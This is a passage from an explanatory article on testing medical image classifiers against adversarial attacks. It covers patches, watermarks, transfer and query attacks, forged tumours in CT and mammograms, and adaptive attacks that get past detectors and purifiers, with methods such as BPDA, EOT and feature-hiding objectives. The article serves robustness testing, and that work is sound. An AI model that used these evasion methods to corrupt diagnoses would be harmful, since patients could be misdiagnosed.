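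The audit's verdict depends heavily on this one result. On the breast tumour data, the defended model's total was 90.41, and the audit rates any model with at least 80 as ready for production. If a stronger attack reduced the model's AUROC to about 0.5, no better than chance, the total would be about 73 and the rating would be only conditional. If the attack reversed the model's ranking of patients, as FGSM did to the undefended model, the total would be about 55 and the audit would not recommend the model.

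An agent earns full marks on the benchmark by matching reference values that Eniolade computed with the same attack. Two of the three agents matched them in all 18 of their runs. An agent that noticed the attack might have failed and reported a much lower score from a stronger attack would have lost marks.

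## Attack families and the access an attacker has

Most of the attacks in the previous section add bounded noise to an image's pixels. An attacker could instead cover part of the image with a patch, warp it or paint in a tumour. The attack family determines which altered images an attacker can use, and access to the model affects how well they can search among those images. If a classifier withstands a noise attack prepared without access to the model, a patch might still fool it, and so might the same kind of noise prepared with a copy of the model.

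### Six attack families

Bounded pixel noise attacks, such as FGSM and PGD, can change any pixel by up to $\epsilon$. Some versions change only part of the image. In *LatAtk*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers of skin and retinal photographs this way. One network outlines the lesion, and another generates noise that the attack adds only inside the outline. They report that the altered images were harder to notice than those of earlier attacks and fooled unfamiliar models more often. Because the noise falls on the tissue that a doctor would examine, a tester has more reason than usual to check that the correct diagnosis hasn't changed.

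A universal perturbation is a single noise pattern that works on many images, like the one Wang and colleagues used against seven pathology models. An attacker computes it once, and malicious software can then add it to each new scan. Such a pattern is harder to find than a separate change for each image, so failing to find one is weaker evidence of robustness.

A patch, like the one that Finlayson and colleagues optimised for chest X-rays, can change the pixels in a small area by any amount. Patches can also be physical. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* (Apostolidis and Papakostas, 2022) describes how Kügler and colleagues drew dots and lines on patients' skin to mislead classifiers of skin images.

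Geometric attacks shift, rotate, stretch or bend an image. In another example from the same paper, Chen and colleagues deformed scans to imitate natural differences in anatomy, which misled software that outlines structures in medical images.

Watermarks are an unusual case because hospitals may add them for security. A digital watermark hides information in the image, such as the patient's details, so that staff can check where the image came from and whether anyone has altered it. Apostolidis and Papakostas hid messages of 100 to 1,000 bits in X-rays, MRI and CT scans, at four strengths and in up to 81 positions. The strongest setting reduced one network's accuracy on X-rays from 96.8% to 78.7%, and the weakest only to 95.3%. Accuracy fell most on CT scans, by over 50% according to the paper's abstract but by up to 41% according to its conclusion.

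For each setting, the tables give only the watermark position that did the most harm. The paper calls the attack black-box, which it defines as knowing nothing about the model, but an attacker would have to see the model's results to choose the most harmful position. A watermark in a fixed position would usually do less damage.

In the sixth family, generated anatomy, the attacker uses a generative model to add or remove a finding, such as a nodule on a lung scan. The results are harder to interpret because the altered image may really show a different condition.

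### Why resistance may not carry over

The most that bounded noise can shift a linear classifier's score depends only on $\epsilon$ and the sum of the weights' sizes. For example, suppose two linear classifiers take a 224 by 224 greyscale image with pixel values from 0 to 1, and both have weights that average 0.01 in size. One has weights of equal size everywhere, while the other puts half of its total weight on one square of 22 by 22 pixels. Bounded noise with $\epsilon = 0.02$ can shift either classifier's score by about 10.

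Now suppose the attacker covers that square with a patch that changes each pixel by 0.5 in the most harmful direction. The first classifier's score shifts by about 2.4 and the second's by about 125. The two classifiers would be equally vulnerable to a perfect noise attack, but the second is about 50 times as sensitive to the patch.

Geometric changes also fall outside a noise budget. Rotating the same image by one degree moves a point 112 pixels from the centre by about two pixels. Where the edge of a rib crosses dark lung, some pixels change from light to dark, which is far more than 8/255. The film looks almost the same, but a classifier trained on bounded noise has not been trained on such changes.

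In a study of lung scans cited by Apostolidis and Papakostas, Paul and colleagues reduced a model's accuracy by 36% with FGSM, but by only 2 to 3% with an attack that changes a single pixel. The FGSM attack was white-box and the one-pixel attack was black-box, so the gap reflects differences in both attack family and access. The model would have appeared robust to a developer who ran only the one-pixel attack.

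No family of attacks is always the strongest. Apostolidis and Papakostas compared their watermarks with Square Attack and with adversarial images made on other networks using FGSM and PGD. On CT, the watermarks did the most damage to all three networks they tested. On X-rays, the other attacks sometimes did more damage, though they also distorted the images more.

### Scoring each image by its worst result

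Suppose a tester runs three attacks on 100 X-rays that a classifier gets right. These numbers are invented:

| Attack | Images still correct |
|---|---|
| Bounded noise | 70 |
| Patch | 45 |
| Rotation | 60 |
| All three, image by image | 38 |

If the threat model lets the attacker choose any of the three attack families for each image, an image counts as correct only if it survives all of them. Patches leave 45 images correct, but seven of these fail under noise or rotation, so the accuracy under attack is 38%. The lowest single result, 45%, is the accuracy against an attacker who must use the same family on every patient. The average of the three results, about 58%, is not the accuracy against any attacker.

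A reader can't work out the 38 from the other three numbers. The three attacks cause 30, 55 and 40 errors, which could cover all 100 images, so the number that survive all three could be anything from 0 to 45, and the tester has to keep the result for each image. AutoAttack scores its four attacks in the same way, but all four add bounded noise.

The same rule works for AUROC. The tester takes the lowest disease score that any attack produced for each diseased image and the highest for each healthy image, then calculates the AUROC from those scores. The result is only an upper bound on the AUROC under attack, because an attacker might combine families, for example by rotating an image and adding noise to it, or use a family that the tester left out.

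### Generated images and the true finding

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attack that searches for adversarial examples with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images. The attack compresses an X-ray, adds noise to the compressed version and has the diffusion model reconstruct the image, guided by a text prompt that contains a placeholder word. It repeatedly adjusts the network that turns the prompt into numbers until the reconstructed X-ray fools the classifier. These adjustments use the classifier's gradients, so the attack is white-box.

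The team compared it with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that causes an error. One task was to detect atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), and the other covered 15 categories. The table gives AUROC:

| Task and network | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 0.793 | 0.499 | 0.453 | 0.450 | 0.389 |
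| Atelectasis, ResNet | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.745 | 0.689 | 0.565 |
| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 0.678 | 0.649 | 0.663 | 0.534 | 0.403 |
| 15 categories, DenseNet | 0.832 | 0.523 | 0.564 | 0.537 | 0.488 |
| 15 categories, ResNet | 0.781 | 0.516 | 0.503 | 0.538 | 0.453 |
| 15 categories, EfficientNet | 0.799 | 0.523 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.444 |

The diffusion attack did the most damage in every row, but the other attacks may have been badly set up. PGD did less damage than FGSM in three of the six rows, which is one of the warning signs from the previous section. PGD hardly affected the ResNet that detected atelectasis, whereas the PGD attack of Finlayson and colleagues fooled an undefended ResNet on every chest X-ray. The paper doesn't give the budgets or the number of steps for these attacks, so readers can't check whether the comparison was fair.

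The diffusion attack fell far short of fooling the atelectasis classifiers on every image. If it had succeeded, every diseased film would have scored below every healthy one and the AUROC would have been 0. The results show that a generator can find errors, but they are poor evidence that it finds more than a well-run pixel-noise attack would.

Pal and colleagues also checked whether altering the images had changed the diagnosis, which many studies neglect to do. A clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered atelectasis images, but for only 73.8% of those from the 15-category task. For the other 26.2%, a changed prediction may have been correct, so a fairer score would exclude those images. Pal and colleagues call this check an initial assessment and recommend repeating it with several radiologists.

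Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, deliberately changed the finding in the image. They used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes fake images and another learns to recognise them. Their generators inserted cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and removed it from mammograms of patients with cancer. The diagnostic model had classified 363 of the original test images correctly, and it gave the opposite answer for 251 (69.1%) of the fakes made from them. Removing cancer changed the model's answer for 42 of 44 images, and inserting it changed the answer for 209 of 319.

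Zhou and colleagues gave each fake the opposite label from its original. The model's AUROC was 0.94 against these new labels, compared with 0.82 on the real images, so it was good at recognising the diagnosis each fake was meant to show. If the fakes were convincing, many of the model's "errors" were accurate readings of a falsified image.

The reader study can't settle this, because it asked the five radiologists only to judge whether each image was real, not to make a diagnosis. Before any training in spotting fakes, they recognised between 29% and 71% of them. One reader recognised 44% of the fakes and accepted only 61% of the real images as real, which is hardly better than guessing. This supports the earlier claim from Healthcare IT News that the falsified mammograms misled human experts, but only about whether the images were real.

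*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) tested how altering lung scans affects diagnosis. The software cuts a small cube out of a scan, blanks its centre, fills the gap with tissue that contains a large nodule or none, and pastes the cube back. Three radiologists read 70 altered and 30 authentic scans. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans had gained a nodule and declared healthy 94% of those whose cancer had been erased. After learning of the attack, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the first group and 87% of the second. A leading lung cancer screening model misdiagnosed every altered case.

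In this study, the evidence in the scans changed but the patients' condition did not. A radiologist or screening model that reports a realistic inserted nodule has therefore read the scan correctly. The correct label changed for most of these scans, so they are not adversarial examples in the sense used here. A classifier that missed the inserted nodules would probably miss real ones too. A better protection is to ensure that any change made to a scan between the scanner and the reader is detected.

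Most of the diffusion images from Pal and colleagues kept their original diagnosis, so they test the classifier. Nobody knows how many of the mammograms kept theirs. A report that includes generated images needs to give the share on which clinicians would still make the original diagnosis.

### Transfer and query attacks

A transfer attack, one of two common kinds of black-box attack, uses an image prepared on a substitute model. It often works because models that do the same task tend to divide images into categories in similar ways.

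In a query attack, the attacker sends altered images to the target model and uses its outputs to choose the next alterations. Square Attack and SPSA both work this way, using the model's numerical scores. If a device returns only its final diagnosis, the attacker gets much less information from each query and usually needs more queries.

Whether a query attack is practical depends on how the attacker reaches the model. Suppose a device takes two seconds per image and an attack needs 5,000 queries. An attacker with their own copy of the software could finish in under three hours. An attacker who had to submit every image as a patient's scan, in a department that handles 200 scans a day, would need to submit as many fake scans as the department handles in 25 days.

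### How much the substitute matters

The most detailed medical evidence on transfer comes from Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*. They trained two convolutional architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, to detect diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, several diseases in chest X-rays, and the spread of breast cancer in small images of lymph node tissue. The attacker could not query the target and used FGSM or 20 steps of PGD to generate noise limited to about two and a half grey levels out of 255.

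First, the team varied pretraining. Developers often start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs, instead of from random values. The target and the substitute in the table had the same medical training data, and the results are AUROCs averaged over both attacks and both architectures:

| Target and substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
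|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, pretrained target | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, target not pretrained | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, both pretrained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same architecture, neither pretrained | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Different architectures, both pretrained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different architectures, neither pretrained | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

On retinal photographs, an attacker who had never seen the target model's parameters reduced its AUROC from 0.94 to 0.00. The attacker needed only a second network with the same architecture, trained from the same public pretrained weights on the same data. Using a different architecture weakened the attack, but the AUROC still fell to 0.24. The attack was much weaker when only one of the two networks was pretrained, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.86.

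Pretraining made transfer easier on chest X-rays too, but harder on lymph node images. Bortsova and colleagues noticed that pretraining had also improved ordinary performance most on retinal photographs and not at all on lymph node images. They suggest that networks which benefit more from pretraining keep more of what they learned from it, and so resemble each other more. This explanation doesn't fit well with another of their experiments, in which they trained the targets on a tenth of the data. There, pretraining slightly worsened ordinary performance on lymph node images but still made transfer a little easier.

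Next, the team varied the substitute's training data. They trained the target on one half of the development data, without pretraining. They trained the substitute on the same half, on the other half, or on a quarter of the data, taken from the other half.

| Substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
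| Same architecture, other half | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same architecture, part of other half | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different architecture, same data | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different architecture, other half | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different architecture, part of other half | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

In the retinal column, the AUROC under a "black-box attack" ranges from 0.44 to 0.80. The attacks used the same budget, targets and method for making the noise, and differed only in the substitute. A developer who tried only the last substitute could report that the classifier kept 93% of its performance. Both halves came from the same public collection, so a substitute trained on another hospital's images might transfer even less well.

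The team shuffled the adversarial noise among the pixels as a control. Shuffled FGSM noise lowered the retinal AUROC only from 0.86 to 0.85, while unshuffled noise lowered it to 0.44. The larger drop was therefore due to the transferred pattern, not the mere presence of noise.

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues reported much more uniform transfer in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (April 2026). They tested four convolutional networks and three transformers on four medical image collections. Attacks transferred between different transformers succeeded 91% to 93% of the time on average. Increasing the budget 16-fold, from 2/255 to 32/255, hardly changed the success rates, and they concluded that perturbation size does not reliably predict whether an attack succeeds.

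A simpler explanation is that the networks were already misclassifying the images before the attack. Curl and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet without training them further on the medical images. They counted every misclassified image as a successful attack and gave no accuracy for unaltered images. One of the collections has nine types of tissue, so a network that guessed among them would be wrong 89% of the time without an attack. Bortsova and colleagues attacked networks that had learned the task, and found that a larger budget usually did more damage.

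The study's strongest black-box result came from an attack that combined the gradients of several networks. It succeeded 92.3% of the time, compared with about 81% for the other attacks. But it used all the substitutes in an architectural family, and the targets came from the same family, so the attack seems to have used the target's own gradients, which would make it white-box. The study doesn't provide a usable estimate of how often attacks transfer between medical models.

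### Is a weak test enough for a hospital device?

A manufacturer might argue that a weak black-box test is enough because a test need only match the attackers who exist, and people who attack hospitals don't have white-box access to diagnostic models.

The first claim has some support. Bortsova and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most realistic scenario for medical image analysis. Mirsky and colleagues built their forgeries from public lung scans, without using the screening model's gradients. With a hospital's permission, they took 30 seconds to hide a small computer between a CT scanner and the network, then used it to intercept a scan of a medical dummy. An attacker who can forge a tumour that deceives both the radiologist and the software may not need adversarial noise.

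But an attacker may not need the model's parameters if they can build a close substitute from public components. The retinal AUROC of 0.00 came from a transfer attack, which is developed on a substitute model. A manufacturer that trains a popular pretrained network on a public collection gives attackers most of what they need to build one. Bortsova and colleagues recommend keeping design details private and relying less on standard components, but only in addition to other defences. Secrecy makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove them, and its protection may end when the details leak.

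Mirsky and colleagues cite a report that attributes 56% of cyber attacks on the healthcare industry to internal threats. Bortsova and colleagues point out that those who would profit from a changed diagnosis, such as providers and insurers, may already work within the system. Most of these insiders could alter images but not read the model's parameters. An employee of the manufacturer, or an administrator of the server that runs the model, might be able to do both.

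Attackers can also copy a model. They send it many images, record its outputs and train a substitute to reproduce them. They can compute the substitute's gradients, so they can run PGD on it as often as they like and send only the finished image to the real device. They would need many medical images, but these aren't always hard to get. Bortsova and colleagues cite an investigation that found more than 45 million of them freely accessible on unprotected servers.

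Medical devices can also stay in use for years, and Mirsky and colleagues note that CT scanners rarely receive software updates. An assumption about access that is reasonable at launch may therefore not hold for the life of a device. For example, if there were a 5% chance each year (an invented figure) that somebody leaks or copies a model, the chance over ten years would be $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

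An attacker without white-box access can still run a strong search, as the Square Attack result for Xiao's network showed. A real attacker can also try several substitute models and use the best. To match that attacker, a tester has to do the same, because a single transfer from a poor substitute is not enough.

The second claim is more reasonable, because a white-box test may greatly overstate what an outsider could do this year. A hospital choosing between a more robust model and a more secure network needs a realistic estimate of both risks, so black-box tests are worth running too. But the manufacturer already has the model and can run a white-box attack more easily than an outsider could build a good substitute model. If the classifier withstands a strong white-box attack, the manufacturer has much less need to predict what attackers will know.

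### Wording a claim about limited access

True robust accuracy, $R$, depends on which changes the threat model allows, not on who is searching for them. A claim about outsiders concerns a different quantity. Let $R_{\text{lim}}$ be the accuracy that remains under the best attack available to someone with a stated level of access. For a test that stays within that access,

$$R(\epsilon) \leq R_{\text{lim}}(\epsilon) \leq R_A(\epsilon).$$

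To show that outsiders in general would fail, the tester therefore needs both a high $R_A$ and evidence of the attack's power at that level of access. At a minimum, the attack should succeed against a comparable undefended classifier.

With that evidence, a manufacturer could claim, for example, that a retinal classifier is likely to keep an AUROC of at least 0.80 against pixel noise of up to two and a half grey levels. The claim would apply only to attackers who cannot query the device, have neither its parameters nor its private training data, and must rely on substitute models like those tested. The report would have to describe those substitutes, including any that share the product's architecture or pretrained starting point. The claim would not cover patches, and the manufacturer would have to withdraw it if the model leaked.

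## Adaptive attacks on defended classifiers and detectors

Most of the tests described so far were attacks on a classifier alone. A product may surround the classifier with other software, such as a purifier, which cleans each image before classification, or a detector, which rejects images that look altered. An attack designed only for the classifier may fail against such a product, even if an attacker who knew about the other software could easily succeed.

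*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, defines an adaptive attack as one built after a defence has been fully specified, by an attacker who uses knowledge of that defence and is restricted only by the threat model. A survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), adds that adaptive attacks use much the same tools as ordinary ones. They are adaptive because they aim to defeat a particular defence or type of defence.

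### Adaptive, strong and white-box attacks

Suppose a hospital's software sends every chest X-ray to a detector and a classifier, and returns a diagnosis only if the detector accepts the image. A tester runs PGD on the classifier for 1,000 steps. This attack may be strong, and it uses white-box access to the classifier, but it isn't adaptive because nothing in the search steers it away from images the detector rejects. It still wouldn't be adaptive if it ran for 10,000 steps, or if the tester had a copy of the detector but didn't use it in the attack.

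An adaptive attack can also be black-box. An attacker who knows only what kind of detector the hospital uses could train a substitute classifier and a substitute detector, attack both together and send the resulting image to the hospital.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, sort attackers by what they know about a detector. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know the detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows its type and how the developers trained it, but doesn't have the trained detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker has its parameters too. Carlini and Wagner expect any defence to catch the zero-knowledge attacker easily, so they treat doing so as a minimum requirement.

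For a classifier $f$ and a detector that rejects images with a score $D$ above a threshold $\tau$, the attack succeeds only if

$$f(x+\delta)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad D(x+\delta)\leq\tau .$$

Suppose an attack on the classifier alone changes the diagnosis on all 100 test X-rays, but the detector catches 98 of them, leaving two undetected errors. An adaptive attack might change only 90 diagnoses but get 80 of those images past the detector. It would look weaker in a table of classifier accuracy, even though it would cause 40 times as many undetected errors.

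### Designing the attack

The tester starts by listing everything that happens between the image file and the reported diagnosis, including resizing, compression, purification, random choices and the rule for rejecting images. The tester then writes one objective that covers the whole list.

Carlini and Wagner did this for a detector that gives adversarial images a score above zero. They treated "adversarial" as one more category. With $N$ ordinary categories, classifier scores $Z_F$ and detector score $Z_D$, the combined scores are

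$$G(x)_i = Z_F(x)_i \ \text{ for } i \leq N, \qquad G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x)+1)\,\max_j Z_F(x)_j .$$

Suppose the classifier gives "no finding" a score of 6 and "pneumothorax" a score of 2. If the detector's score is 0.5, the extra category gets the highest score, 9, and the system rejects the image. If the detector's score is −0.5, the extra category scores only 3, and the system reports "no finding". (This works as long as the highest ordinary score is positive.) An attack that makes $G$ choose a wrong diagnosis has therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector.

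This detector had caught 98% of adversarial handwritten digits when the attack was not designed to evade it. The combined attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected classifier. The form of $G$ matters because when one term in the objective is much larger than the other, the search tends to make little progress on the smaller one. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious objective often made a defence look considerably more robust than it was.

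Some defences contain a step with no useful slope, such as rounding. For these, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). At each step of the attack, the tester runs the image forward through the real defence. When computing the gradient, which works backwards from the output, the tester replaces the troublesome part with a smooth substitute. If a purifier $g$ returns an image close to the one it received, the simplest substitute is a function that changes nothing and so has a slope of 1. For the current image $\hat{x}$, this gives

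$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})} .$$

Suppose the purifier rounds every pixel to one of 32 grey levels, so that the true slope is zero almost everywhere and PGD doesn't move from its starting image. BPDA computes how the loss would change if the rounded pixel moved, then shifts the original pixel in the direction that raises the loss. After several steps, some pixels cross into the next grey level, which changes the classifier's input. Each estimate is rough, so the attack often needs more steps than usual. The tester has to keep the real purifier in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in the forward pass as well as the backward pass, the attack was far less effective or didn't work at all.

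Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The developers' own attack on this encoding left accuracy on small everyday photographs at 50% with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0%. When the developers combined the encoding with adversarial training, they measured 80% accuracy under attack. BPDA reduced this to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieved alone.

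Expectation over transformation (EOT) is the usual method for defences that make random choices. If a defence applies a random transformation $t$ to the image, the attack follows the average gradient:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\!\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\!\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right].$$

The tester estimates the right-hand side by drawing several transformations at every step. Suppose the slope for one pixel varies between draws according to a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. A single draw then gives the correct sign only 58% of the time, compared with 81% for the average of 20 draws and 98% for the average of 100.

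One such defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers considered an attack over many random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible", and reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. EOT reduced this to 0.0% at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten, so luck with one random draw can't explain the result.

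Finally, the tester checks that the search has converged by applying the warning signs from the earlier section on attack strength to the whole system. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on the defence. The tester also has to run the final images through the real defence, without substitutes or averaged gradients, because an attack has worked only if it succeeds against the real defence.

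### Are medical adversarial images easy to detect?

The clearest medical example starts with *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, in which Ma, Niu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers to detect diabetic retinopathy, pneumothorax and melanoma, the same three tasks that Finlayson and colleagues had studied. PGD with a budget of 1/255 reduced every classifier's accuracy to 0.5% or less. The team then trained detectors to distinguish the altered images from the originals.

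The detectors worked on the network's internal features rather than on the image itself. Kernel density measures how closely an image's features resemble those of training images in the same category. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) compares the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours, layer by layer. The other two detectors were statistical classifiers that used features from the second-last layer, either directly or after coarse rounding. The table shows each detector's lowest AUROC under four attacks, where 1 means that it separated altered and original images perfectly:

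| Detector | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Deep features | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Rounded deep features | 0.989 | 0.876 | 0.865 |
| LID | 0.942 | 0.784 | 0.648 |

The abstract says that simple detectors can achieve over 98%, which is true of the first two rows of the table. Every score below 0.98 was for FGSM, the least effective of the four attacks against the classifiers. A tester who chose the attack that most harmed the classifier would therefore have missed the one that was hardest to detect.

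None of the four attacks took the detectors into account, so this tested only a zero-knowledge attacker, one who is unaware of the detectors. The paper gives a budget for its attacks on the classifiers but not for the detection test. The test on skin images was also small, with only 107 images set aside.

In a further experiment, a detector trained on images from one attack recognised images from the other three with an AUROC of 1.000. This is limited evidence that it would recognise unfamiliar attacks, because the team made the training and test attacks from the same original images, and all four attacks had nearly the same goal, to make the classifier wrong. The experiment did not test attacks also designed to look normal to the detector, and Ma and colleagues suggested that future attacks might fool both the network and the detector.

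There was already reason to doubt LID, one of the detectors. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues had found that it failed on everyday photographs when an attacker who didn't know about the detector pushed the classifier towards a very confident wrong answer. LID's developers had tried their own adaptive attack and reported that the attack failed.

### Hiding an attack among normal features

Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, first asked why the detectors had worked so well. A classifier's last layer calculates each score as a weighted sum of features. In a classifier with two categories, an attack that lowers the cross-entropy loss for the diagnosis it wants pushes feature $i$ in the direction

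$$(1-p)\,(w_{i,\text{target}} - w_{i,\text{original}}),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the target diagnosis and $w$ stands for the weights. The weights don't change during the attack, so every step pushes each feature the same way. After many steps, the features can end up far from those of any clean image, where a detector easily notices them.

The features networks extract from medical images were also easy to move. In one test, the team altered images within a limit of 1/256 to raise the average value of a late layer as much as possible. The average rose by 1.67 on retinal photographs but only by 0.07 on small everyday photographs. Differences in image size and network values may explain part of this gap, but the result suggested that an attacker who could push features so far from normal could also push them back.

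Yao and colleagues added a second term to the attack's objective to do this. For each layer, they described the features of clean images with the target diagnosis as a set of clusters. The new term penalises the distance between the altered image's features and the most likely cluster:

$$J_{\text{HFC}} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\lambda_l}{2}\,(f^l(x)-\mu_l)^{\top}\,\Sigma_l^{-1}\,(f^l(x)-\mu_l).$$

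Here $f^l(x)$ is the set of features in layer $l$, $\mu_l$ is the centre of the cluster, $\Sigma_l$ describes its spread and $\lambda_l$ is the layer's weight. For a single feature, with a cluster centred on 2, a standard deviation of 0.5 and $\lambda_l = 1$, the term is 8 for a value of 4 and 0.5 for a value of 2.5. The attack minimises the sum of this term and the usual loss for the target diagnosis, so it searches for an image that the classifier gets wrong but whose features look ordinary.

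The team tested the method on public collections of 3,663 retinal photographs and 5,863 chest X-rays. The classifiers detected any diabetic retinopathy in the photographs and pneumonia in the X-rays. The final test used roughly 220 photographs and 320 X-rays, after the team set aside images for training the classifiers and detectors and dropped those the classifiers already got wrong.

The table shows how well the detectors performed against PGD at a budget of 1/256, before and after the team added the new term. "Caught" is the share of attacked images that a detector rejects at the threshold that rejects 10% of clean images.

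| Detector | Retina, AUROC | Retina, caught | Chest X-ray, AUROC | Chest X-ray, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.994 → 0.734 | 98.6% → 13.2% | 1.000 → 0.823 | 100% → 50.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.000 → 0.042 | 100% → 0% | 1.000 → 0.000 | 100% → 0% |
| LID | 0.996 → 0.732 | 98.6% → 35.5% | 1.000 → 0.491 | 100% → 1.5% |
| Support vector machine | 0.998 → 0.231 | 99.5% → 0% | 1.000 → 0.058 | 100% → 0% |
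| Neural network | 1.000 → 0.586 | 100% → 8.2% | 1.000 → 0.337 | 100% → 0% |
| Bayesian uncertainty | 0.619 → 0.359 | 9.1% → 0% | 0.492 → 0.262 | 22.7% → 0% |

The Mahalanobis detector measures how far features lie from their usual average. The support vector machine and the neural network learn from examples to distinguish clean features from attacked ones. Bayesian uncertainty measures how much the classifier's scores vary when the tester randomly switches off some features. It detected PGD poorly even before the team changed the attack.

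With the new term, the attack still produced the intended wrong diagnosis on 99.5% of retinal photographs and 90.9% of X-rays. An AUROC near 0 means the detector rated the attacked images as more normal than clean ones.

*Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2023), an extension of the earlier study, assumes an attacker who knows the classifier's parameters but not which detector is in use. The attack is therefore adaptive to detectors that look for unusual features as a group, rather than to any single detector. An attack that used a particular detector's parameters might be more effective.

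The extension added 1,486 CT scans of brain haemorrhages, which a three-dimensional network sorted by cause. The attack with the new term changed the diagnosis on every test scan and reduced the kernel density score from 1.000 to 0.615. The support vector machine was less affected, with an AUROC of 0.755, and still detected about half of the attacked scans.

In both studies, the team also tried the attack without the classifier's parameters. They knew its architecture and prepared the images on a substitute classifier, with a budget of 4/256. On retinal photographs, the attack changed a ResNet-50's diagnosis 68.2% of the time and reduced the Mahalanobis score from 1.000 to 0.091. On X-rays, the score fell from 0.892 to 0.086 for a VGG-16, but only from 0.954 to 0.859 for a ResNet-50. Keeping the parameters secret protected only the detector for the X-ray ResNet-50, and a hospital could not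 have known this in advance.

### What the detection result still shows

Yao and colleagues used different retinal and X-ray collections from Ma and colleagues, but the "before" scores in the table independently confirm Ma and colleagues' finding that feature-based detectors easily recognise ordinary PGD images. Such a detector could be useful against someone who downloads a standard attack and runs it on a medical classifier. It could also help investigators search an archive for images altered before the detector existed.

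Even then, a high AUROC doesn't show that a detector is practical. At the threshold used in the table, a department with 200 clean scans a day would have about 20 false alarms to review. If attacks are rare, nearly all alarms will be false.

The detection scores don't show that adversarial changes necessarily leave a recognisable trace in medical images. The trace came from the objective of the standard attacks and largely disappeared when that objective changed. Medical features are easy to move, which made the original attacks conspicuous but also helped to hide the new one. On small everyday photographs at 8/256, the new term lowered the Mahalanobis score only from 0.914 to 0.827. On X-rays at 1/256, it lowered the score from 1.000 to 0.000.

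### Later detectors and purifiers

In their 2023 study of cancer images, Joel and colleagues also attacked only the classifier, not the detectors meant to defend it. They trained five detectors on images made with the basic iterative method and tested them on images from that attack, FGSM and PGD.

Because larger changes were easier to detect, Joel and colleagues concluded that their detectors were strong against the attacks that posed a serious threat. An adaptive attack can reverse this relationship. Yao and colleagues found that a larger budget $\epsilon$ gave their attack more room to adjust the features, so it evaded the detectors more successfully. A detection rate that rises with $\epsilon$ may therefore show only that the attack wasn't designed to avoid detection.

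Joel and colleagues also compared detection with adversarial training, on equal numbers of clean and attacked images at a budget of 0.004:

| Accuracy on the mixed images | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Detector | 75.6% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |
| Both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 80.0% |

The team calculated the detector's accuracy by excluding the attacked images it rejected and counting the clean images it rejected as errors. The accuracies on CT and mammography are almost the same as the classifier's ordinary accuracy, as expected if the detector removed nearly every attacked image. The description suggests that all four systems were tested on the same attacked images, which were created using the original classifier. If so, the adversarially trained networks faced only a transfer attack, and the comparison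 doesn't show how either defence would perform against an attacker who targeted it.

Adversarial training, as used in the 2026 CT study by Balli and colleagues, is simpler to test because it adds no separate component. FGSM tests the whole defence if the tester computes the gradients on the retrained network. Even then, a failed FGSM attack can be poor evidence of robustness, as the dip in FGSM's success at large perturbation budgets suggested.

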